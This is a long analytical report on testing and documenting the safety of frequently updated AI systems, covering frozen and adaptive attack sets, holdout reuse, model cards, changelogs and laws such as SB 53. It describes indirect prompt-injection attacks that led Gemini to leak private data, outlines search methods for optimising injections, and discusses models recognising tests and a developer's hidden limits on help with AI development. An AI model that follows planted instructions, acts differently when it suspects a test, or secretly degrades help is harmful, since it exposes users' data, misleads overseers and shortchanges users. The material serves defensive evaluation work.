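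Version 1.0 used one judge throughout, but a frozen judge can still be wrong. On a sample that people had labelled, this judge passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. Those error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe answers and 83.6% of unsafe ones would flag at least 37.9% of any set of answers, yet this one flagged only 18.65% of the answers given under attack. The labelled sample was probably harder to judge than average. A judge's error rate therefore depends on the answers it grades, and hardening a model changes those answers.

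A tester who switches to a better judge can keep results comparable over time by rescoring the stored answers. If the old system's failure rate falls from 12% to 8% on the same answers, the change of judge caused the four-point drop.

Settings raise a similar problem, because a product's defaults change. A tester who always uses high reasoning effort can compare versions fairly, but may measure a configuration that few people use, as with Claude Code in March 2026. It makes sense to run the set twice, once with the original settings and once with the current defaults.

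### The Gemini study

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows both the use and the danger of a frozen set. Google DeepMind tested whether an instruction planted in an email or calendar event could make Gemini send a user's private data, such as a passport number, to an attacker. An attack counted as successful only if Gemini called the function that sent the data. The attacker didn't know the private data or the earlier conversation, so one injection had to work across many invented conversations.

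Three attacks searched for injections that would make Gemini take a harmful action. In Actor-Critic, one model writes an injection and another suggests improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini will take that action. Beam Search starts with a blunt request, adds random tokens, and keeps those that raise the probability. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) uses only Gemini's responses, and refines the injections that bring Gemini closest to making the desired function call. In every setting, at least one of the three attacks worked on over 70% of test cases against an undefended Gemini 2.0, and finding a highly successful injection cost less than $10.

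The team then used these methods to harden Gemini 2.5. They used a model to generate many thousands of variants of the successful injections, paired the variants with safe responses, and trained Gemini on the pairs. They left some tools out of the training data. Of the two tools that the study reports on in detail, the data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

The frozen test used 1,799 prompts containing injections optimised against Gemini 2.0. The prompts used five tools that did not appear in the hardening data. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Holding out whole tools is better than holding out single attacks, so a developer could easily have stopped testing there and reported a fivefold improvement.

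Shi and colleagues instead ran the three searches again, this time against Gemini 2.5. The table gives the success rate of the best injection each search found for stealing a passport number.

| Scenario | Search method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email (tool used in training) | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (tool held out) | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
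| | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The reported average reduction of about 47% in attack success rate from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 2.5 is in percentage points. But an attacker can choose the best method, and the best method's success rate fell by 46 points for email and only 5 for the calendar. TAP also needed fewer queries to find its best injection. It took 2,160 in each scenario against Gemini 2.5, compared with 2,700 and 4,320 against Gemini 2.0.

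Shi and colleagues write that without the adaptive attacks, they would have "incorrectly concluded" that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is. The 18% and 94.6% figures differ partly because the first is an average over many injections and the second is for the single best one, and the scenarios also differed. Even so, a calendar attack that works about 19 times out of 20 is hard to reconcile with the impression that the 18% gives.

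The fall from 92% to 18% probably overstates the effect of the hardening too. The injections had been tuned to Gemini 2.0, so more of them would have failed against almost any other model, hardened or not. MLCommons normally leaves out models used to create its attacks, because the attacks would be unfairly effective against them. To isolate the effect of the hardening, a tester would replay the 1,799 prompts on a copy of Gemini 2.5 trained without the hardening data.

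The adaptive results may also be too favourable. Shi and colleagues concede that they used the same attack methods in training and testing, and they call the protection against other, unknown attacks "unquantifiable". OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red have the same overlap between training and testing.

The frozen set was still worth running because it showed that most of the old injections had stopped working, and many attackers copy what worked before. Replaying old attacks can also reveal weaknesses that adaptive attacks miss. In an earlier experiment, Shi and colleagues added eight defences to Gemini 2.0, one at a time, and tried all three search methods against each. The replayed attack did better than the adaptive one in eight of the 24 combinations. The researchers suspect that some defences disrupt the search without stopping the attack.

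### How reuse wears out a sealed set

A sealed set loses value each time a developer uses it to choose between versions, even if nobody ever trains on it. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate versions, each with a true failure rate of 10%, and tests them all on the same 1,000 sealed attacks. By luck, some will score a little above 10% and some a little below. If their errors are independent, the lowest score will on average be about:

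p − c × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the true failure rate, n is the number of attacks, and c grows with the number of candidates, from about 1.5 for ten to 2.5 for 100. The square root comes to 0.95 percentage points, so the best of ten candidates will appear to fail about 8.5% of the time, and the best of 100 about 7.6%. With 100 candidates, the developer appears to have cut failures by a quarter, but the chosen version will still fail 10% of the time on fresh attacks. The next candidate will also tend to look worse by comparison, because the chosen version's score was lucky.

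Real candidates usually come from the same model and fail on many of the same attacks, so their errors aren't independent. If three-quarters of the variance in their scores is shared, the effect halves and the best score among 100 candidates is about 8.8%. The same kind of selection affects public rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few favoured companies could privately test many variants on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, and publish only the best. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points.

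The damage is worse when a developer combines many small choices. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 random attributes for each record and labeled the records at random, so no program could predict the labels more than 50% of the time. They then simulated an analyst who kept attributes that seemed to correlate with the labels in both the training data and the held-out data, and combined 500 of them into a program. It scored over 63% on the held-out data but 50% on new data. Each attribute had matched the held-out labels slightly by chance, and combining the attributes added up these chance matches. A developer who tries 500 small changes and keeps the ones that lower the failure rate on a sealed set does much the same thing.

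### Limiting what each test reveals

Dwork and colleagues propose a gatekeeper program, called Thresholdout, that gives away as little as possible about the sealed data. Applied to attacks, it would work like this:

1. The developer measures a version's failure rate on its own attacks and submits the version.
2. The gatekeeper compares that rate with the one on the sealed attacks, adding a little random noise.
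3. If the two are close, it returns the developer's own figure, which reveals only that they are close.
4. If they are far apart, it returns the sealed figure with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

With high probability, every answer is provably close to the true rate in the population from which the sealed items came. The developer can ask a number of questions exponential in the number of items, provided that the two rates rarely disagree. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) calls this limit on disagreements a weakness of the method.

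The proof requires far more data than any red team has. To get 100 answers accurate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 5.5 million items under the formula, even with the smallest possible budget for disagreements. Dwork and colleagues don't intend these values for direct use, and in their experiment 10,000 held-out records and looser settings were enough to prevent the overfitting. It is sensible for a developer to use the method, but they can't cite the theorem as evidence for a set of 1,000 attacks.

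*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) offers a simpler rule for competitions. The organiser reveals a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The organiser also rounds each new score to the nearest multiple of the margin. If the margin is one percentage point and a developer's best failure rate so far is 6%, a version that scores 5.6% gets "6%" back, while one that scores 4.7% gets "5%". The developer therefore can't learn from tiny, random improvements.

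With k submissions and n items, the error in the best score is at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3). This bound grows very slowly with k, whereas the error can grow with the square root of k when every score is released, as is usual. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can get the error below the order of (log k / n)^(1/2), even if the participants choose all their submissions in advance. Their formula needs less data than the one for Thresholdout, but a five-point guarantee for the same 100 submissions would still take nearly 300,000 items. If one participant holds several accounts, the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015). A developer that submits under several product names would have the same advantage.

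The Ladder has a more serious flaw for this purpose. It reports only the best result so far, so a version that scores 9% also gets "6%" back. That is fine for a competition, but a developer hardening a product needs to know about regressions. The third party could add a separate warning for any large regression, though this would reveal a little more with each test.

Both methods assume that the items are drawn independently from one fixed population, and they guarantee an accurate estimate only for that population. Attackers, however, change what they send once they see what fails. The main problem in the Gemini study was that the injections were optimised against Gemini 2.0, not that they were reused. A new batch optimised against the same model would presumably also have given about 18%, and that figure would have been equally poor evidence about someone attacking Gemini 2.5. Even a test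 set that has stayed sealed can measure resistance only to the attackers who supplied it.

### Leaks, perfect scores and models that recognise a test

Attacks in a sealed test set can get into the training data by accident. Testing a closed model means sending every prompt to the developer's servers, where the developer may log it. Maple and colleagues tested only models with public weights, partly for this reason and partly because some developers' terms may forbid adversarial testing. Anyone testing a closed model therefore needs an agreement with the developer on how long it keeps the prompts and whether it may train on them.

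Public benchmarks can't be protected in this way. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) scored 26 benchmarks on how well they guard against 57 ways of misleading their users, and found significant risks in all of them. The team rates the severity of one failure, letting developers run the test as often as they like, at 0.8 out of 1, which is in its worst category, "catastrophic". They estimate that refusing to run the test on demand makes this failure 70% less likely. The scores rest on expert judgment, and five reviewers who scored the same benchmark agreed only moderately. Several team members also work on the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, whose parent benchmark, AILuminate, is among the 26.

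Even without a leak, a set stops being informative once almost every attack in it fails. If attacks succeed 0.02% of the time against one version and 0.002% against another, 1,799 prompts will probably produce no successes against either, hiding a tenfold difference. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had resisted every attack in OpenAI's archive from a human competition, but outside attackers who could adapt still succeeded. A saturated set can go into the regression archive, where any successful attack would reveal a regression, but it can no longer show improvement.

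A good score on known attacks may also mean that a model has learned what jailbreaks look like. Three of the eight models that Maple and colleagues tested, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave fewer unsafe answers to disguised requests than to the same requests in plain words. The models may have refused because they recognised the disguise, they may have failed to understand the request, or the judge may have failed to understand the answer. The results don't show which. If the models recognised the disguise, a new disguise might work much better.

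Models can often recognise tests in general. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a total of 746 records and asked them which came from safety and ability tests and which from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, where guessing would give 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each closed developer did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a similar distinction inside six models by training a simple classifier on their internal signals.

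*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and found that recognising a test and behaving differently in one can diverge substantially. Kaplan cites research in which reasoning models behaved much the same when they said they were being tested. He also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual because it expects to be graded, or worse because it believes that a simulated bank transfer can't hurt anyone. Li and colleagues recommend reporting a test's results together with how recognisable the test is. Testers can also build cases from real emails and web pages, with the owners' permission, instead of invented ones.

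### Combining three tests

No single evaluation set can do all three of these jobs: detect regressions, measure progress and reflect attackers' current methods. A developer therefore needs three tests for each claim about a changing system.

The first is the regression archive. The developer runs the whole archive on every version and counts the negative flips as well as the total. This takes only computing time, so the developer can do it even for a product that changes weekly.

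The second is a sealed set held by a third party, which runs it rarely, perhaps once a quarter. The third party should fix the number of runs in advance, publish every result, and give the developer a rounded score but not the individual attacks. It should also replace only part of the set each year, so that each edition overlaps with the last.

When a sealed attack works, the tester knows of a real weakness and isn't fully reporting it. Maple and colleagues suggest telling developers the attack's general mechanism and which safeguard it defeats, but not the exact prompts. That seems reasonable for minor failures. If an attack could do serious harm, the tester should report it in full at once, move it to the archive and write a replacement, because users' safety matters more than a consistent series of scores.

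The third test is a new adaptive attack on every version, with a fixed budget. The budget should specify the number of attempts per scenario, the computing power, the hours of human work and what the attackers know about the system. Fixing it in advance stops a developer from ending the search while the results still look good. An automated attacker can test every version, and skilled people can attack at longer intervals. Some of the attack methods also need to be ones the developer never used in training, which the Gemini study lacked.

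How the results disagree helps to identify the problem. If old attacks in the archive fail but similar ones in the sealed set succeed, the system has probably memorised its training examples. If the system does well on both sets but adaptive attacks succeed, as with Gemini 2.5's calendar tool, it has learned to resist little beyond old attacks. If results get worse only on the archive, the latest fix has probably undone an earlier one.

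The developer should pay for most of this, since it earns money from the product and decides how often to change it. But a tester that depends on one company for its income has a reason to be lenient. An annual fee, paid whatever the results, would weaken that incentive, and a fund supported by several developers would weaken it further. Governments already pay for some testing through their AI institutes, and could hold the sealed sets for the most dangerous kinds of misuse. Industry bodies such as MLCommons can share the cost too, but they may be only partly independent. One of the MLCommons benchmark's authors works at Google DeepMind, and two of the eight models tested are Google's. MLCommons reduces the room for favouritism by choosing models mainly by number of downloads.

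### Comparing years when attackers improve

An adaptive test gets harder as attackers get better, so its results from different years aren't directly comparable. Suppose the best attacker of 2026 succeeds in 30% of scenarios against that year's version, and the best attacker of 2027 also succeeds in 30% against the next. The system may have improved a lot or not at all. To find out, the tester has to run each attacker against each version. These figures are invented:

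| | 2026 attacker | 2027 attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 version | 30% | 60% |
| 2027 version | 10% | 30% |

The hardening worked, because both attackers succeed less often against the newer version. But attackers also improved. The newer attacker succeeds more often against either version, and users in 2027 are no safer than they were in 2026. A frozen set gives only the first column, the results for the older attacker, where failures fall by two-thirds. The tester can fill in the top right cell, the newer attacker against the 2026 version, only if the developer has kept that version in working order.

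If the old version is gone, a tester can use a fixed reference system instead, preferably a model with public weights. MLCommons grades systems this way, dividing each system's rate of unsafe answers by a reference model's rate. The ratio adjusts for harder attacks, but it can hide an increase in successful attacks on the product. For example, attacks might succeed 20% of the time against the product and 40% against the reference, then 30% and 60% a year later because attackers have improved. The ratio is 0.5 both times, which MLCommons would grade "Very Good", although attacks on the product now succeed 1.5 times as often. The tester should therefore publish the raw rates next to the grade.

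## Model cards and changelogs as records of a changing system

A test result is useful only if readers can tell which version of the system it describes. Developers publish most of their results in a model card or system card, a document that accompanies a release and reports the system's intended uses, tests and limits. After a hardening update, parts of the card may no longer apply. Readers then depend on the developer to revise the card or keep a changelog, a dated public record of what changed between versions.

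### The card as first proposed

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes that every released model come with a one- to two-page record, called a model card. The paper's main concern is bias, which companies had often discovered only after deploying a model. The card has nine sections, including basic details, intended uses and test results for different groups of people. One field gives the model's version and how it differs from earlier ones, so that readers can match known bugs to the right version.

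One of Mitchell and colleagues' two example cards covers a classifier that flags toxic comments. The card shows results for versions 1 and 5 on the same synthetic sentences. Version 1 did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay", and version 5 did much better after its developers worked on the problem. Mitchell and colleagues took this as a reason to update the card with every release. Comparing the old and new versions on one fixed test is also a good way to report a hardening update.

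"Model Cards for Model Reporting" assumes that a model is finished at release, that any change gets a new version number, and that users interact with the model alone. A chatbot whose filter changes overnight under the same name violates all three assumptions. Mitchell and colleagues also wanted test data to be public so that others could rerun the tests, but a set of attacks that has to stay secret would no longer be useful once published.

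System cards from 2025 and 2026 are much broader. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) complained that most system cards describe the model and leave out the parts around it. Fable 5's 319-page card addresses this by covering its classifiers, outside testing and what happens to blocked requests. But this breadth also means that one card describes several versions. Anthropic ran some tests on Mythos 5, without the extra safeguards, and others on Fable 5. For the biological weapons tests, its experts probed an earlier version that had not been trained to refuse and that no customer ever used. This is a sensible way to measure ability, because refusals would hide it. Anthropic didn't compare that version directly with the final one, though it expected their dangerous abilities to be similar.

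### Which statements expire

A hardening update makes some of a model card's statements outdated but not others. The table sorts four statements from Fable 5's card.

| Statement in the card | If Anthropic retrains a filter | If Anthropic changes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The training data include public web pages and text from other models | Still true | Incomplete, because it omits the new training data |
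| Without safeguards, the model is far better than Opus 4.8 at tasks such as writing exploits | Still true | Needs new tests |
| Breaking the cybersecurity safeguards is extremely difficult | Needs new tests | Needs new tests, because the model's own refusals are one of the safeguards |
| With safeguards, Fable 5 does about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks | Needs new tests | Probably still true, if the filter catches as much as before |

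A statement can go out of date even when Fable 5 stays the same. Anthropic's apps send blocked requests to "the most recent Claude Opus model", so the comparison in the last row needs updating with each new Opus.

A model's safety also depends on its hidden instructions. Anthropic found that the new model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with this by changing the instructions on claude.ai, its chat site. The fix lasts only as long as those instructions do, and it doesn't cover programs that use the model through the API without them. Anthropic likewise reports in the Opus 5 card that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai than through the API with no such instructions.

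*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) proposes that research papers include a short statement, which would suit system cards as well. The statement gives the dates of the tests and the exact model and configuration, specifies whether the finding concerns one moment, current ability, the behaviour of a deployed system or something longer-lasting, and lists the relevant versions that have appeared since. The list is the hard part because somebody has to update the card after the release.

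### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do after a release

Anthropic revises its cards and lists the revisions at the front. Most of them correct the document rather than record changes to the system. In the card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered one benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6%. Some corrections are more important. Anthropic had written that Opus 4.5 trained only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark, and then disclosed that the training data had also included public test puzzles, though the reported scores came from a separate set. Readers can easily miss a correction like that among minor edits. *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026), by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks edits to company documents, counted 251 modified sentences in one July revision, many of them changes to spacing, punctuation or page numbers.

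Model card changelogs don't reliably include hardening updates. As of 22 July 2026, the changelog in Fable 5's card had no entry for the classifier that Anthropic had added on 1 July and announced in a blog post. Anthropic published a new card for Fable 5.1 in September, but wrote an addendum to the existing card for the smaller step from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1.

OpenAI relies more on supplements. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, the page that collects its cards, lists an addendum for the "October 29, 2026 Update" to GPT-6 Luna. Putting the date in the title is good practice, because readers couldn't identify the version from the model's name alone. The old cards seem to change little. ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* (2026) recorded two edits to the GPT-5.5 card page that summer, and both only replaced links to other research.

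According to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*, OpenAI has also set up a Safety Evaluations Hub, which it promised to update periodically because system cards give safety results only at launch. These updates help only if the tests can still detect a change. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI conceded that its standard test for disallowed content had become so easy that it no longer showed small differences between models. Smaller hardening updates may go unrecorded. For example, the release notes for Atlas never mentioned the hardened checkpoint.

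*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) notes that Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reports how the model's refusal rate and safety scores differ from those of Gemini 3 Pro. This is a proper before-and-after comparison, but it covers two major releases, and Google may have retrained the filters many times in between.

Abraham and Bucknall scored the public records of nine companies that sell access to their own models. Eight kept a changelog, but only two flagged safety-relevant changes in it. Three or four (the paper gives both figures) described changes in the behaviour of existing models. OpenAI scored highest with 23 points out of 37, Anthropic got 20, Google got 18, and Meta scored lowest with 8.

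Readers usually can't match a test result to a version. OpenAI's GPT-5 card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while API customers request names such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the card doesn't link the two. Of the nine companies Abraham and Bucknall assessed, only Anthropic identified the exact version it had tested. They gave it partial credit because some of its results are the highest score among several internal versions. None of the seven companies with both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated version the chatbot was running. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one in the card.

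Seven of the companies published numerical safety results, and six compared new versions of their models with old ones. One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence. They could see only public documents, so a low score doesn't prove that a company's internal records are poor.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition changed the criteria and added companies, so the fall doesn't exactly measure a decline in openness. The index also found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a system has learned to resist attacks in general or only the ones in the test. According to *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), developers rarely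 update their documentation after making changes for safety.

### GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3?

OpenAI's records differ on when it began hardening its models. Its July 2026 blog post on GPT-Red says that OpenAI had used the attacker's precursors in training each production model "since GPT-5.3". OpenAI's paper has almost the same sentence, but with "since GPT-5.2". The paper later dates the practice to "as early as GPT-5.2", so its "since" includes GPT-5.2 itself. The post may contain a slip, or it may leave out a small early trial.

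The difference matters to anyone measuring what this training achieved, because their baseline should be the last model that went without it. That model is GPT-5.2 according to the post, but GPT-5.1 according to the paper. If the paper is right, using GPT-5.2 as the baseline will underestimate the effect, because GPT-5.2 already includes part of the improvement.

In one of the paper's experiments, OpenAI replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on models that it calls held-out, meaning that GPT-Red had not trained against them. These included versions up to GPT-5.2, and some attacks worked nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. But GPT-5.2 may itself have trained on similar attacks from GPT-Red's precursors. A changelog listing the automated attackers used in training each model would have settled whether it had.

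### The hidden limits in Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, one paragraph of the model card disclosed that the system would give worse help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. These limits would "not be visible to the user", in the original wording quoted by Willison (2026), whereas for cybersecurity and biology, users would see a notice when another model took over. The methods for limiting help with AI development included altering the user's prompt and steering the model's internal signals. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's estimate that these limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

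AI researchers and policy experts protested within hours, including some who usually side with Anthropic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes the critics' view that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user it won't. Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible. Flagged requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8, and API users would get a reason for any refusal.

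*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust and takes time to build. According to Anthropic, a hidden safeguard can be narrower, so the company could release the model sooner with few false alarms.

The hidden limits affected a tiny share of traffic, but that share probably included people who test models for a living. Anyone who measured Fable 5's skill at AI development in those first days may have measured the limits instead, and could not tell which answers were affected. Their results should therefore include the date of testing.

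The card was useful here because critics learned of the limits from it. The revised card is less helpful as a record. In the changelog entry for 11 June, Anthropic reports that it changed the behaviour of these safeguards and rewrote the descriptions, but doesn't mention that users couldn't see the old ones at work. This item comes last in a list that includes American spelling and minor formatting. Anthropic also deleted a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier limits because it was "no longer relevant", though it was still relevant to anyone studying what people had used on 9 June. The new behaviour was still rolling out that week, so not every user's system changed on the date of the entry.

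### A draft entry for a hardening update

The entry below is for the imaginary email assistant from the earlier example of a complete safety claim. On 20 May, its developer claimed that an automated attacker with 1,000 attempts per scenario would succeed in fewer than 5% of scenarios. The developer has since learned of a new kind of attack and retrained a filter. All figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
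|---|---|
| Version | Build of 3 June, replacing the build of 20 May. Signed identifier attached |
| Dates | Tests on 1 and 2 June. Rollout from 3 June, complete on 4 June |
| Parts changed | Injection filter retrained. No change to weights, hidden instructions, tools or routing |
| Class of attack | Instructions hidden in calendar invitations. Reported by an outside researcher on 28 May |
| Same class, held out of training | 400 variants of 20 ideas: 232 succeeded before, 12 after |
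| Adaptive attacker, now using the new class | 200 scenarios, 1,000 attempts each: success in 31 before, 6 after |
| Archive of old attacks | 1,000 attacks: 30 succeeded before, 19 after |
| Regressions | Four archived attacks work again, none of which exposes private data. Fix due by 10 June |
| Harmless emails wrongly blocked | 40 of 10,000 before, 65 after |
| Not tested | Jailbreaks by the user |
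| Claims withdrawn | "Below 5% of scenarios" (20 May). New claim: below 6%, with 95% confidence, for 30 days or until the next change |
| Withheld | Text of the attacks, until 1 September. The auditor has it now |

The update improves the system, but the developer still has to withdraw its 5% claim. Its tests of the May build did not yet include attacks through calendar invitations. With those attacks included, the attacker succeeds in six scenarios even after the fix, and the 5% claim allowed at most four. The results do support a 6% claim, because a system that failed in 6% of scenarios would have six or fewer failures only about 4% of the time. If the changelog listed only improvements, customers would keep relying on a claim the developer could no longer support.

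Anthropic's announcements of its two classifier updates to Fable 5 each omitted a result. The cybersecurity announcement gave no figure for the extra harmless requests flagged, and the biology announcement gave no results for attacks. Readers need both results for each update, because a filter can catch more attacks by flagging more harmless requests, or flag fewer harmless requests by missing more attacks.

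### Secrecy, cost and self-assessment

The most serious objection to such detailed entries is that they help attackers. Criminals could use a list of regressions, for example, to find attacks that work right now. Delayed disclosure avoids much of this risk. The developer can publish the counts and a broad description at once, and the technique later, as software companies often do with security flaws. The delay should have a firm end date, or the developer could keep an embarrassing attack secret forever. It may also have to be longer than for ordinary software, because variants of an attack often still work after the patch. For regressions, the public needs only the number and severity until the fix is released.

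Anthropic's point about probing is harder to answer. A visible refusal shows attackers which attempts failed, and such feedback makes attacks much stronger. But a developer can keep secret how a filter works and still tell users when it has acted on their request. Users who aren't told may rely on a weakened answer. Anthropic warned that there might be more false alarms with visible refusals while it refined the new classifiers, but that seems acceptable for a product that people pay for and researchers test.

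Documenting every build is a lot of work for a developer that updates daily, but software can fill in most of each entry. The release system supplies the version, dates and parts changed, and the tests on the archive and the harmless emails can run automatically on every build. People need to write only the description of the attack and the claims withdrawn. The developer could publish a short entry for each build and run the expensive adaptive attack less often, as long as it marks the claims that are waiting for a new test. It should also list safety changes separately from spelling corrections.

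Developers would still be assessing their own work. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's quality depends on the integrity of the people who write it, and suggested outside audits as a complement. A developer could keep full private logs of every test and let an auditor inspect a random sample. If 10% of a year's daily entries are wrong, an auditor who checks 30 entries at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one error. Sampling can also reveal honest mistakes, such as two documents that give different starting dates.

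Governments already have some of this access. OpenAI built special configurations of its system for the UK's AI Security Institute to test, and Anthropic has promised to share the safeguards it builds after significant jailbreaks with the US government for independent testing. Ordinary researchers are worse off. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so.

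Signed version identifiers would help connect a model card or changelog entry to the system in use. The developer would compute a hash of the whole system, including the weights and routing rules, sign it and return it with every answer. Researchers could then record which version they tested without learning what was in it. The hosting company Replicate already labels each model deployment with such a hash and keeps old versions available.

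A signature proves only that the developer made the statement. A dishonest developer could attach the June identifier to answers from another build, and a customer couldn't compute the hash to check. An auditor with access to the archived build could compute the hash, send the same prompts to that build and to the public product, and compare the answers.

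## When a change is large enough to require new evidence

A developer that ships a new build every day can't repeat every test every day, so somebody has to decide which updates need new evidence.

A change is material to a safety claim if it could make the claim false, so the same update can be material to one claim but not another. Changes outside the system count too, because a new attack can make a claim false even if the developer hasn't changed the system.

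This definition is hard to apply directly because nobody can be certain what a change has done until they test it. Rules therefore rely on more easily observed events, called triggers. Two imaginary updates to a chatbot show how well different triggers work. In the first, the developer retrains a small filter overnight, and the new filter no longer detects an old kind of attack, so that attack's success rate rises from 1% to 30%. In the second, the developer spends months retraining the main model to write better Portuguese, and no attack becomes easier or harder.

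| Trigger | Filter update that lets an attack through | Retraining for Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Any change of weights | Caught, if the filter's weights count | Needless tests |
| Training compute above a limit | Missed | Needless tests |
| Measured change in resistance to attacks | Caught, if the measurement includes that attack | No tests |
| New ability | Missed | No tests, unless better Portuguese counts |
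| New serious attack | Missed until someone retries the old attack | No tests |
| Elapsed time | Caught at the next deadline | Tests only if a deadline falls due |

Training compute is a reasonable guide to what a model can do, but a poor guide to whether a change requires new evidence. Retraining a small filter may take less than a millionth of the computing power used to train the main model, so a compute threshold could miss it. A rule based on changes to weights would miss a rewritten hidden instruction. Requiring new tests after any change is safer but expensive, so it suits uses where a failure would be serious. *Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, part of a standard from the software security nonprofit OWASP, requires customers to re-evaluate security before continuing a high-risk process if the provider changes the model, version or routing behind it.

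Measuring resistance to attacks works in both cases, but it requires a first test to decide whether to run the full tests, which is practical if the first test is quick. Suppose the developer replays ten archived attacks from each of 30 classes, and each attack normally succeeds 1% of the time. The bad filter raises the expected total only from three successes to about six, and an unchanged system would reach six about 8% of the time. A better rule than using the total is to run the full tests if any single class has two or more successes. That rule would catch the bad filter about 85% of the time and raise a false alarm for about 12% of harmless updates.

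A quick test can't detect attacks missing from the archive, so the developer needs other triggers. It makes sense to run the quick test after every change to any part of the system, and the full tests after a bad result, a new ability or tool, or a new serious attack. Every claim should also expire after a set time, in case the other triggers miss something.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers "frontier" models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise in the report its assessments of catastrophic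 risk and how far outsiders took part in them. A system card can serve as the report.

The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer has to explain in its published safety framework how it decides what counts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI presents as its framework under SB 53, never uses the phrase. It lists events that would make OpenAI update a report, such as a material change in abilities through further training, but only for models subject to the EU's AI Act. OpenAI also makes the weak commitment that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model.

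A clear definition might still not cover filters. SB 53 requires a new report when a developer modifies a frontier model, and a separate filter is usually far too small to count as a frontier model. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* raised another gap, which is whether the duty also applies when someone other than the original developer modifies the model. The enacted law puts the duty on "frontier developers", which probably leaves out most people who only fine-tune a model with public weights.

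SB 53's ban on misleading statements may matter more for hardening than its reporting duty. The law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless they acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable. A developer that keeps repeating earlier test results when it knows its latest filter lets an old attack through would have a weak defence, even if the update was small.

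The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same rule on modified models. It also lets large developers set their own test for a substantial modification, though they have to describe it "in detail". The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a developer breaks its own framework. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and could use its rulemaking power to define a substantial modification, which the law does not do.

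Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An update that lets strangers read a user's email would normally not meet either definition.

### The EU's rules for powerful models

The EU's AI Act has separate duties for providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

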